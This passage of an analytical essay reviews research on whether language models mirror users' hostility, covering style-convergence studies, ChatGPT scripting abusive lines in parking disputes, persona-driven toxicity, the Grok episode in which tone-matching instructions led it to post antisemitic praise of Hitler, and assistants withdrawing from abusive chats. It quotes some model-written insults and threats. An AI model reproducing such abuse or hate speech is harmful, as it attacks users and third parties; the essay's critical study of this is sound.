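Online arguments are the most relevant to language models because they are already text. In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang, Chang and colleagues studied 1,270 conversations between Wikipedia editors that all began politely, half of which later turned into a personal attack. People who saw only the opening comment and first reply from two conversations picked the one that would go wrong 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program that used signs of politeness was right about 62 percent of the time. Conversations with thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more likely to stay civil, while those with blunt questions and sentences that opened with "you" were more likely to lead to an attack. So a hostile exchange can grow from something milder than an insult. A test might catch this if it began with a polite but pointed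 user, but would miss it if it began with abuse.

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues gave 667 people either an easy quiz or a frustratingly hard one, then asked them to join the discussion below a news article. The discussion began with either troll comments or neutral ones. About 35 percent of posts counted as trolling when people had taken the easy quiz and seen neutral comments. The hard quiz or the troll comments alone raised this to just under half, and the two together raised it to 68 percent.

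The earlier comments were not aimed at the participants, who had only seen how other people were behaving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hostility can spread by example, without retaliation. A similar influence can reduce hostility in workplaces. Portland State University's *Why you gotta be so rude?* reports that employees in more civil workgroups are less likely to return rudeness, as are older employees and those with more control over their jobs.

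Online hostility does not seem to rise steadily. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco et al., 2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. Longer conversations contained more toxic language, but toxicity did not necessarily increase as a conversation went on, and it did not reliably drive people away. These averages can hide quarrels that escalated among others that cooled, and the toxicity scores behind them would miss a move from crude insults to worse ones. Still, if most online arguments escalated, a dataset this large should have shown it clearly.

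Many of these arguments have more than two participants. In *Incivility in Online Discussion as a Collective Phenomenon*, Rains, Coe and colleagues (2025) studied three weeks of comments in an online news community and identified three recurring sequences of uncivil messages, which they treat as the work of a group. Culpeper and colleagues compared online and face-to-face arguments and found little difference in the overall amount of impoliteness, but the two settings differed in how impoliteness escalated and in what third parties did. Someone who answers a remark with an insult in front of others may be defending their reputation or entertaining readers, and might ignore the same remark in private.

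### What a model could learn from all this

Four causes of escalation run through these studies, and a model trained on text would stand in a different relation to each.

Meier and Gross trace retaliation to a sense of injustice, a threat to one's standing, anger and worn-out self-control. A language model has no job or reputation to protect and does not get tired over a working day. But it can learn to write angry replies from text by people who felt injured, without feeling injured itself.

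Misjudging force, at least as people did in the finger experiment, requires a body, and a model has no movements whose effects it must subtract. But if people did overshoot when they traded insults, their written quarrels would get harsher from line to line, and a model could learn to overshoot from that text without misjudging anything itself.

Local norms carry over to language models most easily, since in a comment section they consist of text. Earlier hostile text made a hostile reply more likely from the people who had just read troll comments, much as it does from a model with a hostile conversation in its context window. This suggests that a model's own earlier insults could matter as much as the user's, because both show what sort of conversation it is.

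People on forums write some jibes to impress onlookers. A model trained on forum posts might reproduce these jibes in a private chat, where there are no onlookers, because the words alone don't always show whom the writer was trying to impress.

The wording of insults is also easy for a model to learn, because most insults are explicit and it can reproduce them without grasping subtle slights. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites two studies of impoliteness, one of face-to-face disputes and one of YouTube comments. In both, around nine in ten impolite remarks were explicit, and in the face-to-face disputes they used conventional formulas.

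Restraint is harder to learn from text than retaliation because much of it leaves no written record. People who ignore an insult at work, walk away, or close a forum page write no reply, so written quarrels probably make retaliation look more common than it is. A chat model also normally has to reply on every turn, so it cannot stay silent, which is the most common human response.

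## Whether models take on the style of their users

A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, so its reply will resemble the user's message if replies in its training text often resembled the messages they answered. Such resemblance is common in human text. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee describe an experiment in which researchers telephoned shopkeepers and asked, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock". A model that has learnt this habit will give "at" a higher probability after a question that contains it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee also found that people on Twitter matched each other's use of small grammatical words more than film characters did, in every category counted.

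Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o adapts its grammar to its partner over long conversations. They suggest this happens because the model has the exact wording of the conversation available, which people soon forget. They gave 17 copies of the model different ways of speaking and had them discuss, in pairs, what makes a day good. They then took grammatical constructions from the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. The odds that the partner had used a construction were about 22 percent higher than for a speaker from an unrelated conversation, compared with about 26 percent higher for people in recorded telephone calls. No human took part in the GPT-4o conversations, so the study doesn't show how a model responds to a user.

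### Taking over one side of a conversation

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested sixteen models on conversations that people had written or spoken: 707 everyday dialogues by English learners, 1,000 film dialogues and 1,000 radio interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. A model took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards, while the other speaker's lines stayed as they were. The models came from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were their instruction-tuned versions.

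Blevins and colleagues compared each reply with the turn just before it. For length, they used a score that is 1 when two turns match exactly:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

If the message has 10 words and the reply has 30, the score is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. The researchers applied the same formula to nine classes of function words, such as articles, pronouns and negations. They also measured what share of a reply's words were absent from the previous turn, and how often the reply repeated proper nouns.

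Any two turns of English share some words, so the researchers ran the same measurements on a randomly chosen turn from the same dataset. They also ran them on the human speaker's original reply, which shows how much convergence is normal at that point in the conversation.

Sixteen models and three datasets made 48 combinations. In 41 of them, the model's replies had significantly fewer new words than the random turns. In 38, they had significantly fewer than the human replies, which Blevins and colleagues call over-convergence. Results were more mixed for individual classes of function words, with models over-converging in 10 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the class.

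The set-up could explain part of this. The researchers capped replies at 40 tokens, while turns in the radio interviews averaged 48 words, and a short reply to a long turn has a good chance of using mostly words from that turn.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The table averages the scores that Blevins and colleagues report for the eight base models and the eight tuned ones. More convergence means a lower share of new words and higher scores on the other two measures. The table leaves out length because the published length scores for the radio interviews duplicate those for the films.

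| Measure | Dataset | Random turn | Human reply | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Everyday | 78.9% | 75.7% | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| | Film | 79.0% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| | Radio | 58.9% | 58.6% | 49.6% | 63.0% |
| Function-word match | Everyday | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| | Film | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | Radio | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repeated proper nouns | Everyday | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
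| | Film | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| | Radio | 1.0% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 20.3% |

Base models reused more of the previous speaker's words than tuned models in all three datasets, and they matched function words more closely in two. Tuning usually brought the models closer to human behaviour, although in the radio interviews tuned models used a larger share of new words than people did. However, tuned models repeated proper nouns more often than base models in all three datasets, and in the everyday dialogues they did so more than three times as often as people. Larger models tended to match the previous speaker slightly less than smaller ones, but none of the differences by size was statistically significant.

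Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to fit its input closely, while instruction tuning encourages it to add new information. This would support the argument's third premise in a general form, since it would mean that tuning limits convergence.

The function-word scores are weaker evidence than they look, though, because two turns can match when both lack a type of word. In one of the everyday dialogues, a customer buying flowers says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some" baby's breath, which introduces a quantifier that the customer's line lacks. The base version of Llama 70B asks "Do you want them delivered?" and scores higher because it has no quantifier either. Only 27 percent of the human turns contained a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will match most turns without responding to anything in them. Tuned Gemma models had the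 opposite problem. The largest one used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 percent of its replies, which lowered its score.

The same flaw would be serious in a test of hostility. Most messages are civil, so a model that never insults anyone would match nearly all of them and appear to mirror its users extremely well.

The results differ again for grammar. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalysed the models' replies in the everyday dialogues and counted how many grammatical patterns from the previous turn each reply reused. All sixteen models reused more patterns from the actual previous turn than from an unrelated one. The odds of reusing any given pattern were 56 percent higher for tuned models than for base models.

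But tuned replies contained more grammatical patterns, which gave them more chances to overlap. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of patterns, the result reversed, and the tuned models' odds were about 40 percent lower. Tuned replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns, and their overlap increased less when the real turn replaced the unrelated one.

Eberstadt's results suggest that, for grammar, tuning raised the equivalent of the constant $c$ and lowered that of the gain $d$ in the equation $r = c + d \cdot u$. A tuned model seems to have a stronger style of its own and to follow the other speaker less. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also supports this. A base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall at reproducing the variety of human writing, while a tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on some texts, which had almost the same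 style scores.

If civility works the same way, tuning may have both weakened an old tendency and given the model a new way of speaking. Neither possibility is enough to predict what removing refusals would do, because the tuned models differ from the base models by all of post-training, not just safety tuning. An uncensored model made from a tuned one still has its instruction tuning, so the base-model column in the table is a poor predictor of its behavior.

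### Real users and ChatGPT

In 2026, Blevins moved from borrowed dialogues to real chats and measured both sides of the conversation. The chats came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, including English, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

The symmetrical matching score cannot separate what the model does from what the user does, so Blevins used the measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had applied to films. This measure is how often replies contain a feature when the preceding message contains it, minus how often replies contain it overall.

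A short exchange about the crashing program is enough to work one out, with negation words such as "not" and "no" as the feature. The user writes "It does not run", and the assistant answers "It does not find the file". To "I have no such file", it answers "Create it in the same folder". The user then reports "Now it prints twice" and gets "Delete line 9", and a final "That works" gets "Good". Two of the user's messages contain a negation, and one of the two replies to them does, which gives 0.5. Of all four replies, one contains a negation, which gives 0.25. The convergence score is therefore

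$$0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$$

An assistant that never wrote a negation would score zero because both rates would be zero, so the measure avoids the problem with the florist. Four replies are far too few for a reliable score, since one more "not" in the final reply would reduce it to zero.

In the English chats, ChatGPT's convergence score averaged 0.068 across the nine classes of function words, and its users' averaged 0.035. The gap was wider for common nouns, at 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for users. The model converged more than its users in all eight languages. People talking to each other scored 0.036 on function words in the everyday dialogues and about 0.02 in an online technical support channel.

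A score of 0.068 means that a kind of word was about 7 percentage points more likely to appear in a reply when the user had just used it. That effect is modest, but the measure probably understates it for common words, because ChatGPT writes long replies and almost any long reply contains a preposition, whatever the user wrote. Negations are less common, so the user's wording can affect the score more, and the model scored 0.213 on them.

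The noun score has the opposite weakness. A useful answer to a question about a file usually has to mention the file, so high convergence on nouns may mostly reflect staying on the subject. The same may be true of the tuned models' habit of repeating proper nouns.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, also found that the model adapts more than the user. In 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o, they measured how much more similar the function words in each turn were to those in the partner's previous turn than to those in a random turn from another conversation. This difference was 1.8 times as large for the model as for the user.

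They also tracked the model's extra similarity over time. It was 0.171 in the first reply, then averaged 0.068 over the next ten and stayed flat. Users started lower and slowly moved closer to the model, mainly in how often they wrote "I" and "you". Blevins likewise found no consistent rise over the course of a chat. If hostility followed the same pattern, a model's mirroring would be strongest in its first reply to an angry user and would not build afterwards.

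Following the style of each message is different from growing more alike over a conversation. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences became more similar in complexity as they talked. In four of five sets of conversations between people, they did so on at least one of four measures. In 7,850 English and 234 German chats between people and language models, they did so on none of the four. Similarity did grow when the researchers compared the overall pattern across all four measures, but this is hard to interpret because that comparison can match one speaker's longer sentences with a different kind of complexity in the other's.

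These results are compatible with the turn-by-turn ones. A model could write slightly simpler sentences whenever the user does and still be as far from the user's style at the end of a chat as at the beginning. Wang and colleagues also pooled chats with many models, so convergence by one model might not have shown up in the results if others did not converge.

### From wording to hostility

These studies support the first premise only in part. When the wording of a message changes, a model's reply changes too, usually to become more like the message, and often by more than a person's reply would. But the studies measure word use, sentence length or grammar, not whether a reply attacks anyone.

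A convergence score based on word overlap can rank an apology above a counter-insult, which is the wrong order for detecting hostility mirroring. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "You are not even a good calculator." The apology "You are right, that was not a good answer" takes five of its nine words from the insult, so only 44 percent of its words are new, and it would count as strongly convergent. The counter-insult "It takes an idiot to break a program in ten lines" shares only the word "a" with the insult, so 91 percent of its words are new.

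Whether models pick up a user's hostility along with the wording depends partly on why they converge on the user's style. Blevins and colleagues doubt that models converge for the same reasons people do, because a language model lacks the social and communicative goals that lead people to adjust their speech. The models also converged on different classes of function words than the people they replaced did. Blevins and colleagues propose that the convergence comes from pretraining on complete documents, often by a single author, in which the style of one passage is a good predictor of the style of the next.

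The over-convergence could arise because models treat a conversation a little like one author's document. Two people in a conversation write somewhat differently, and a model that does this will make them sound too similar. An insult would then make the rest of the text more likely to be hostile, whoever is speaking.

However, the models did distinguish between speakers. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the person it had replaced more than those of the other person. If an assistant has been polite for five turns, its next reply would therefore be influenced by its own politeness as well as by the user's anger. Once it has insulted the user, the same tendency would make further insults more likely.

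Emotional tone is more closely related to hostility than grammar is. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) had 87 people each write a story with one of four tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The person and the model took turns adding a sentence or two for ten rounds, and the researchers scored each contribution on a scale from negative to positive. When a person's contribution was one unit more negative, the model's next one was 0.23 units more negative on average. The corresponding effect of the model on the person was only about 0.09 units. The models' contributions were also slightly more positive overall than the people's.

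These slopes are gains in the sense used for hostility. Their product is about 0.02, far below 1, the value at which an exchange starts to escalate. If nothing else sustained it, a dark turn would lose nearly all its influence within one round. The model's slope may even overstate how far the model adopts a person's mood, because after one writer kills a character, the other can hardly follow with a cheerful scene. The two writers were also working together, so a grim sentence added to the plot without attacking either of them.

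## Models asked to speak as someone in a quarrel

An exchange of insults is a closer test of mirroring than a shared story, because a grim sentence in a story isn't aimed at anyone. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper took five real arguments over parking from YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT 4.0 what each speaker would say next. It eventually wrote lines such as "I swear I'll key your fucking car".

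Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Whether the models' insults support a claim like that depends on how the researchers asked for and scored them.

### Five parking disputes

The people who uploaded the clips labelled them "rude" or "nasty". In one, a woman drives the wrong way round a British car park while a man films her and passers-by join in. In another, two people without children take a space reserved for families, and a father objects.

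For each turn, Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT the setting and everything the people in the car park had said so far. They asked for "the most plausible response" by a named speaker to a specific line, then asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. For the next turn, they used what the real person had said in the recording instead of ChatGPT's response, so ChatGPT's responses never changed the provocations that followed.

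This changes how one should read the paper's main example of a spiral, which prints four of ChatGPT's lines in a row but leaves out the real person's words that each line answered. A driver dares a man to "say it to my face", the man answers "Come on then big man", the driver calls him a "speccy little gobshite", and the man threatens to key the car. Without the person's words, the lines look like a quarrel that ChatGPT had with itself.

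### Scoring an insult

Tantucci and Culpeper gave every turn an impoliteness score:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{constructions} + \text{impolite words} + \text{personal address} + \text{scaled length}$$

A construction is a stock pattern for being rude, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. A turn that contains "you" also gets 1 point for personal address. "You fucking idiot" gets 2 for the construction, 2 for the impolite words and 1 for "you", which makes 5 before length is taken into account. "Idiot" alone gets 3.

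Scaled length is how many standard deviations a turn's word count is above or below the average. The one-word answer "No" scores −1.3. In a 24-word turn, a passer-by tells the driver that her mouth is disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed. That turn scores 2.6 for length and about 9.5 in total.

Counting features like these is more repeatable than asking people how offended they feel, and the coders agreed closely when they checked a fifth of the data. But the score depends heavily on length. "Get out of taking fucking pictures" scores 2.5, while a civil explanation of 24 words would score 2.6 for its length alone. Sarcasm adds nothing to the score because the researchers recorded implied insults separately.

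### How ChatGPT's lines compared with people's

The table gives the averages implied by the paper's regressions. The last column shows the difference between people and ChatGPT, with the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference, according to the statistical model.

| Measure | ChatGPT | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score per turn | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
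| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Reciprocity (0 means a match) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 (−0.44 to 0.65) |

People were ruder than ChatGPT overall, and much of the gap came from swearing and other impolite words. People used more than one such word every three turns, compared with about one every eight for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT more often used implied insults instead, in 27 percent of its turns compared with 9 percent of people's. When a driver asked a man how he would like his glasses splattered over his face, the real man swore at him. Playing the man, ChatGPT replied, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" That reply is hostile, but it scores little beyond the point for "you". The 0.53 gap therefore probably overstates how much gentler ChatGPT's lines were.

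Tantucci and Culpeper interpret the sarcasm as mild retaliation that avoids escalation, and they found lower reciprocity after implied insults in both sets of conversations. The people in the recordings never heard ChatGPT's sarcasm, so we can't tell whether it would have calmed them, and many drivers would take "real tough guy" as a challenge to fight.

The wording of the request, rather than safety tuning, may partly explain why the models' lines were milder on average than the real speakers'. The most plausible next line is a typical one, and people in a rage sometimes say untypical things. If a speaker makes nine mild remarks and then launches into a tirade, the best guess each time may be a mild remark, and the ten guesses will then be milder on average than what the speaker said. Safety tuning is a more natural explanation for the switch from swearing to sarcasm. Running a base model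 on the same transcripts would help to separate the two explanations.

### Did ChatGPT match the hostility it answered?

The paper concludes that ChatGPT's replies "normally matched" the impoliteness of the turns they followed, as people's did. Its evidence is the bottom row of the table, where the difference between ChatGPT and people is close to zero.

But the range around that difference runs from −0.44 to 0.65, which includes both zero and differences larger than the 0.53 that the paper treats as a clear finding elsewhere. There are too few disputes to tell equal reciprocity from a substantial gap.

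The result is also hard to fit with the top row. People's lines averaged about 1.57 and ChatGPT's replies averaged 1.04, so the replies should have been about half a point milder on average than the lines they answered. A reciprocity value near zero would make sense if the calculation compared ChatGPT's lines with one another instead of with the people's lines they answered.

Even a perfect match between averages would not establish mirroring, because a model that was equally rude to everyone could produce that match with a gain of zero. Tantucci and Culpeper scored both the replies and the lines that prompted them, but they report no regression that estimates the gain.

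### Did it escalate?

In the finding that attracted the most attention, ChatGPT's lines became ruder as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points a turn, or a little over one point in fifteen turns. The text of the accepted manuscript gives the range for this estimate as 0.1 to 0.14, which doesn't contain 0.08. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the text is probably missing a zero. If the appendix is correct, the rise is likely to be real but could be very small.

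Even if the rise is real, ChatGPT may not have been escalating. Culpeper and colleagues had studied the same disputes and found that the people in them grew ruder as they went on. ChatGPT's replies would therefore grow more hostile even at a constant gain. With a gain of 0.5, an increase of 0.16 points a turn in the people's lines would produce ChatGPT's increase of 0.08. The regression can't rule this out because it includes the turn number but not the hostility of the line ChatGPT was answering.

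Adding that measure would give a much better test:

$$r_t = c + d \cdot u_t + k \cdot t$$

Here $u_t$ is the hostility of the line that ChatGPT answers at turn $t$, and $k$ is the rise in ChatGPT's own hostility that remains after accounting for $u_t$. If $k$ stayed above zero, something in the conversation besides the latest provocation would be making ChatGPT's lines harsher. If it fell to zero, ChatGPT would only have been following other people's escalation.

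Length also affects the score, with each extra word adding about 0.17 points in the paper's worked examples. If the same scale applied to ChatGPT's lines, seven more words per line by the end of fifteen turns would produce the entire rise without any extra rudeness. The word "gobshite" and the threat to the car show that more than length changed, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much nastier the lines became.

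The abstract attributes the change to ChatGPT's "working memory" overriding its moral safeguards. ChatGPT's weights stay the same during a chat, so the change came from the longer transcript. The added text made it easier to predict how these particular people talked, and after repeated threats, another threat was a reasonable prediction.

### Predicting a speaker and answering as the assistant

None of the insults in the transcripts was aimed at ChatGPT. ChatGPT showed no hostility to the researcher using it, who had politely asked for predictions. Its predictions attacked motorists who would never read them.

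Tantucci and Culpeper say that they did not ask ChatGPT to reproduce human conversations, only to respond autonomously to each turn. But their prompt asks for the most plausible response by a named speaker, which suggests otherwise. ChatGPT also treats the task as prediction in its explanations. In one, it calls its line "the projected reply" and discusses whether the man, labelled C, would escalate or justify himself. A model's explanations are poor evidence of how it produced its words, but these consistently describe C in the third person and never present the quarrel as ChatGPT's own.

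At some points, ChatGPT stopped to ask whether the abusive material was for an academic project and not meant to cause harm. It therefore spoke both as a cautious assistant to the researcher and as a furious motorist, and the scores cover only what it said as the motorist.

ChatGPT also probably didn't have to override a safeguard to write these lines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally put that request above its policy against abuse, because the policy has lower authority. Predicting what an angry driver would say seems less of a problem than insulting the user on request.

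The experiment does help with one of the doubts about the third premise, because safety tuning had not removed ChatGPT's ability to write a personal, well-aimed insult. A tuned model can still produce the hostile reply when it plays someone else. This doesn't mean the assistant is holding back such a reply whenever a user is rude, just as writing convincing thugs doesn't mean a novelist is restraining an urge to threaten the reader.

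### Characters built from a person's own posts

Some prompts tell a model to speak as a particular person, which brings the hostility closer to being the model's own. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 people who had argued about the 2024 American presidential election on X. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek each replied, as the simulated person, to a post that the real person had answered. One version of the prompt gave only the person's political leaning, and the other gave their username, biography and 30 of their earlier posts.

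About 5 percent of the real people's replies had a toxicity score above 0.6. Models given only a person's leaning seldom wrote anything toxic. Adding the 30 posts made toxic replies more common, and Google's models wrote them more often than the real people did.

Nudo and colleagues then ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. If a model wrote just as the person did, its reply would be the most toxic of the 31 texts about 3 percent of the time. The ranks for Google's models peaked sharply at that extreme, and replies from nearly all the models tended to fall in the more toxic half. The task could explain some of this, if people are ruder when replying to political posts than elsewhere.

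The models exaggerated harmless habits too. DeepSeek's replies used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people's did. Nudo and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate a person's most noticeable traits. A model imitating a user who swears in three posts out of 30 may therefore swear much more often than the user does.

In the equation $r = c + d \cdot u$, this looks like a higher $c$. The researchers varied the information the model was given about its character but not the hostility of the post it answered, so they could not measure the gain $d$. Each model replied only once, so they could not measure escalation either. Toxicity scores are also similar for contempt toward a presidential candidate and contempt toward the person receiving the reply.

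Stereotyping could also explain an odd result from the car park. The real passenger joined one dispute by saying "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?" ChatGPT had her say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." Tantucci and Culpeper find it especially worrying that ChatGPT was ruder than the person. But nobody had insulted the passenger, so this was hardly retaliation. ChatGPT had written the kind of bystander people expect in a shouting match, and the real one happened to be polite. Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025) had already concluded in *AI, be less 'stereotypical'* that ChatGPT could reproduce human interaction "only stereotypically".

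Safety tuning seems to affect the kind of hostility a character shows. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models playing villains often replaced subtle manipulation with shallow, direct aggression. Performance dropped most in villain roles for models known for strong safety tuning, such as Anthropic's Claude family. GLM-4.6 ranked first as a villain but only tenth as a general chatbot. The paper suggests that safety training penalizes deceitful language more heavily than ordinary aggression. ChatGPT did nearly the reverse in the car park, replacing open abuse with sarcasm. Both results would make sense if tuning discouraged deceit and swearing in particular but still allowed a character to be unpleasant in other ways.

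*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigning a model different personas changed both the toxicity of its output and its pattern of refusals, with no change to the weights. This gives some support to the fourth premise, since refusal and civility might both depend on which character the model is playing, but a persona could equally well affect them for separate reasons. Either way, anyone who gives uncensored models personas in a simulated forum needs to know how hostile the original models would be with the same personas.

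### Grok and the instruction to match a post's tone

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users' posts on X. On 8 July 2025, a few lines of instructions led it to praise Adolf Hitler, call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. xAI took it offline and apologized a few days later.

According to xAI's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the evening of 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three of them for Grok's behavior. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be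 engaging.

xAI said that the instruction about tone made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread, "including any unsavory posts", over responding responsibly or refusing. The three lines also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech.

Telling a model to reflect the tone of each post makes its style depend on the message, which raises $d$, whereas telling it to talk like a pirate mainly changes $c$, because a pirate talks the same way to everybody. If the model reflects the tone of hostile posts as well as cheerful ones, the developer has asked for mirroring, probably without meaning to. Telling the model it is "not afraid to offend" would also add to $c$, which may be why Grok sometimes posted Nazi references without any prompting.

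Still, Grok's behaviour is weak evidence that a model will turn on a person who insults it. Much of the abuse was aimed at Jews, not at the users Grok was answering. xAI described Grok as going along with hateful users, which is agreement rather than mirroring, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI also had an interest in blaming a handful of instructions. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The instructions may well have triggered the behaviour, and removing them may have stopped it. But the model's weights determined how it would follow them, and another model given the same three lines might have matched a post's slang while declining to praise Hitler.

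### The "AI moral dilemma"

Tantucci and Culpeper see results like theirs as symptoms of an "AI moral dilemma". Developers want a model that behaves like a human but never returns an insult, although humans do. Tantucci and Culpeper call this conflict "hardly solvable" because a system built to imitate people will imitate their quarrels as well as their cooperation.

The argument holds whether or not ChatGPT was angry or speaking for itself. A tuned model has to retain information about how people quarrel to interpret an angry user's messages or write a believable novel. Training therefore can't simply delete that information, and the model's civility has to depend on whether it treats a conversation as one that calls for civility. This depends partly on the text of the conversation, which grows with every turn while the weights stay fixed. According to xAI, instructions to sound human and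 match the tone of a post were enough to make Grok uncivil. Learning that a chatbot was playing a role is unlikely to console someone it has abused on a public site.

This is good evidence that civility is fragile. The claim that the conflict has no solution is much weaker, because it depends on retaliation being the human response. Most of the employees in the workplace studies did not retaliate, and a model that imitates a patient clerk is as faithful to human behaviour as one that imitates a driver in a car park. Preference tuning exists largely to choose which of these behaviours a model imitates, and ranking instructions by priority can determine when a user may ask for a different one.

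The paper cites a case in which ChatGPT 4.0 seems to have kept its patient character. Quan and Chen (2025) gave it rude prompts directly, without asking it to play a motorist, and it became less engaged than with polite prompts, but not clearly impolite.

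## Assistants answering abuse in their own voice

When a user insults a tuned assistant that isn't playing a character, it usually keeps working, objects to the tone or withdraws. Guey and colleagues measured how often eight models did each of these in July 2026. They did not count insults by the models, so the evidence on whether assistants ever insult users in return comes from other, mostly older models.

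### Working, pausing and leaving

Each conversation used five user messages written in advance. The first was an ordinary request. The next four kept the same task but escalated from frustration to an insult, then personal abuse, then sustained abuse. There were eight such scripts, covering coding, factual questions, planning and writing. Each model went through every script three times in English and three times in Chinese, for 48 conversations. Each model also had eight conversations with repeated ordinary frustration but no personal insults, bringing the total across all models to 448. The researchers supplied no system prompt, though the companies running the models may have added instructions or filters.

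Three other language models labelled every reply by majority vote. An assistant counted as leaving for good if it said unconditionally that it would not continue and offered no way to resume. It counted as withdrawing softly if it stepped back in any other way, such as by offering to help once the user was ready. The table covers each model's 48 replies to the final, most abusive message. A reply could have several labels, but not both kinds of withdrawal.

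| Model | Left for good | Withdrew softly | Said help was available | Worked on the task | Addressed the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
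| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

Tuned assistants respond to abuse in different ways. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 mostly continued the task while commenting on the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 always said that help was available but did any work in only 7 replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro left half the time and never mentioned the tone. Two models from the same developer also differed, as GPT-5.5 never left for good, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in almost a third of its conversations.

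The figures for leaving are more reliable than those for soft withdrawal because the automatic labels agreed more closely with human coders on leaving (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on soft withdrawal (0.64 to 0.68).

The study could easily have counted a returned insult under a harmless-sounding category. For example, "You're rude and you can't code, so change line 4" works on the task and addresses the user's tone. Grok's 36 comments on tone may have been courteous or cutting, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. The study therefore shows how often these assistants withdrew, but not whether they mirrored the user. Guey and colleagues published all 2,240 replies, so anyone could relabel them for attacks on the user without repeating the experiment.

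The timing is also hard to interpret. No model left for good in the first three turns. In 384 conversations across all eight models, this happened 4 times at the fourth turn and 62 times at the fifth. Abuse accumulating in the context window might explain the increase, but the fifth message was also the harshest. The researchers also ran two of the scripts with steady frustration instead of abuse. On those two scripts, models left in 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. This suggests the abuse mattered more than the number of turns, although the two sets of messages differed in more than harshness.

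When an assistant said it was leaving, that also changed nothing in the experiment, because the script sent its next message anyway. In three of the four conversations where an assistant said at the fourth turn that it was leaving for good, its fifth reply no longer said so.

### Mistaking a quotation for an attack

In *The Toxicity Echo Effect*, Takács simulated conversations between a model instructed to write toxic, aggressive messages and another acting as a helpful assistant. The attacker was always Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and the assistants were six open-weight models with 3 billion to 47 billion parameters. A message counted as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.5. By that standard, 98.1 percent of the attacker's messages and 1.7 percent of the assistants' replies were toxic.

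Mistral-7B was also one of the six assistants, and in that role it wrote only six toxic replies, in four conversations. Under the other prompt it was abusive almost every time it spoke, although the conversations were full of abuse in both cases. As with ChatGPT in the car park, its restraint as an assistant came more from the role than from any inability to write an insult.

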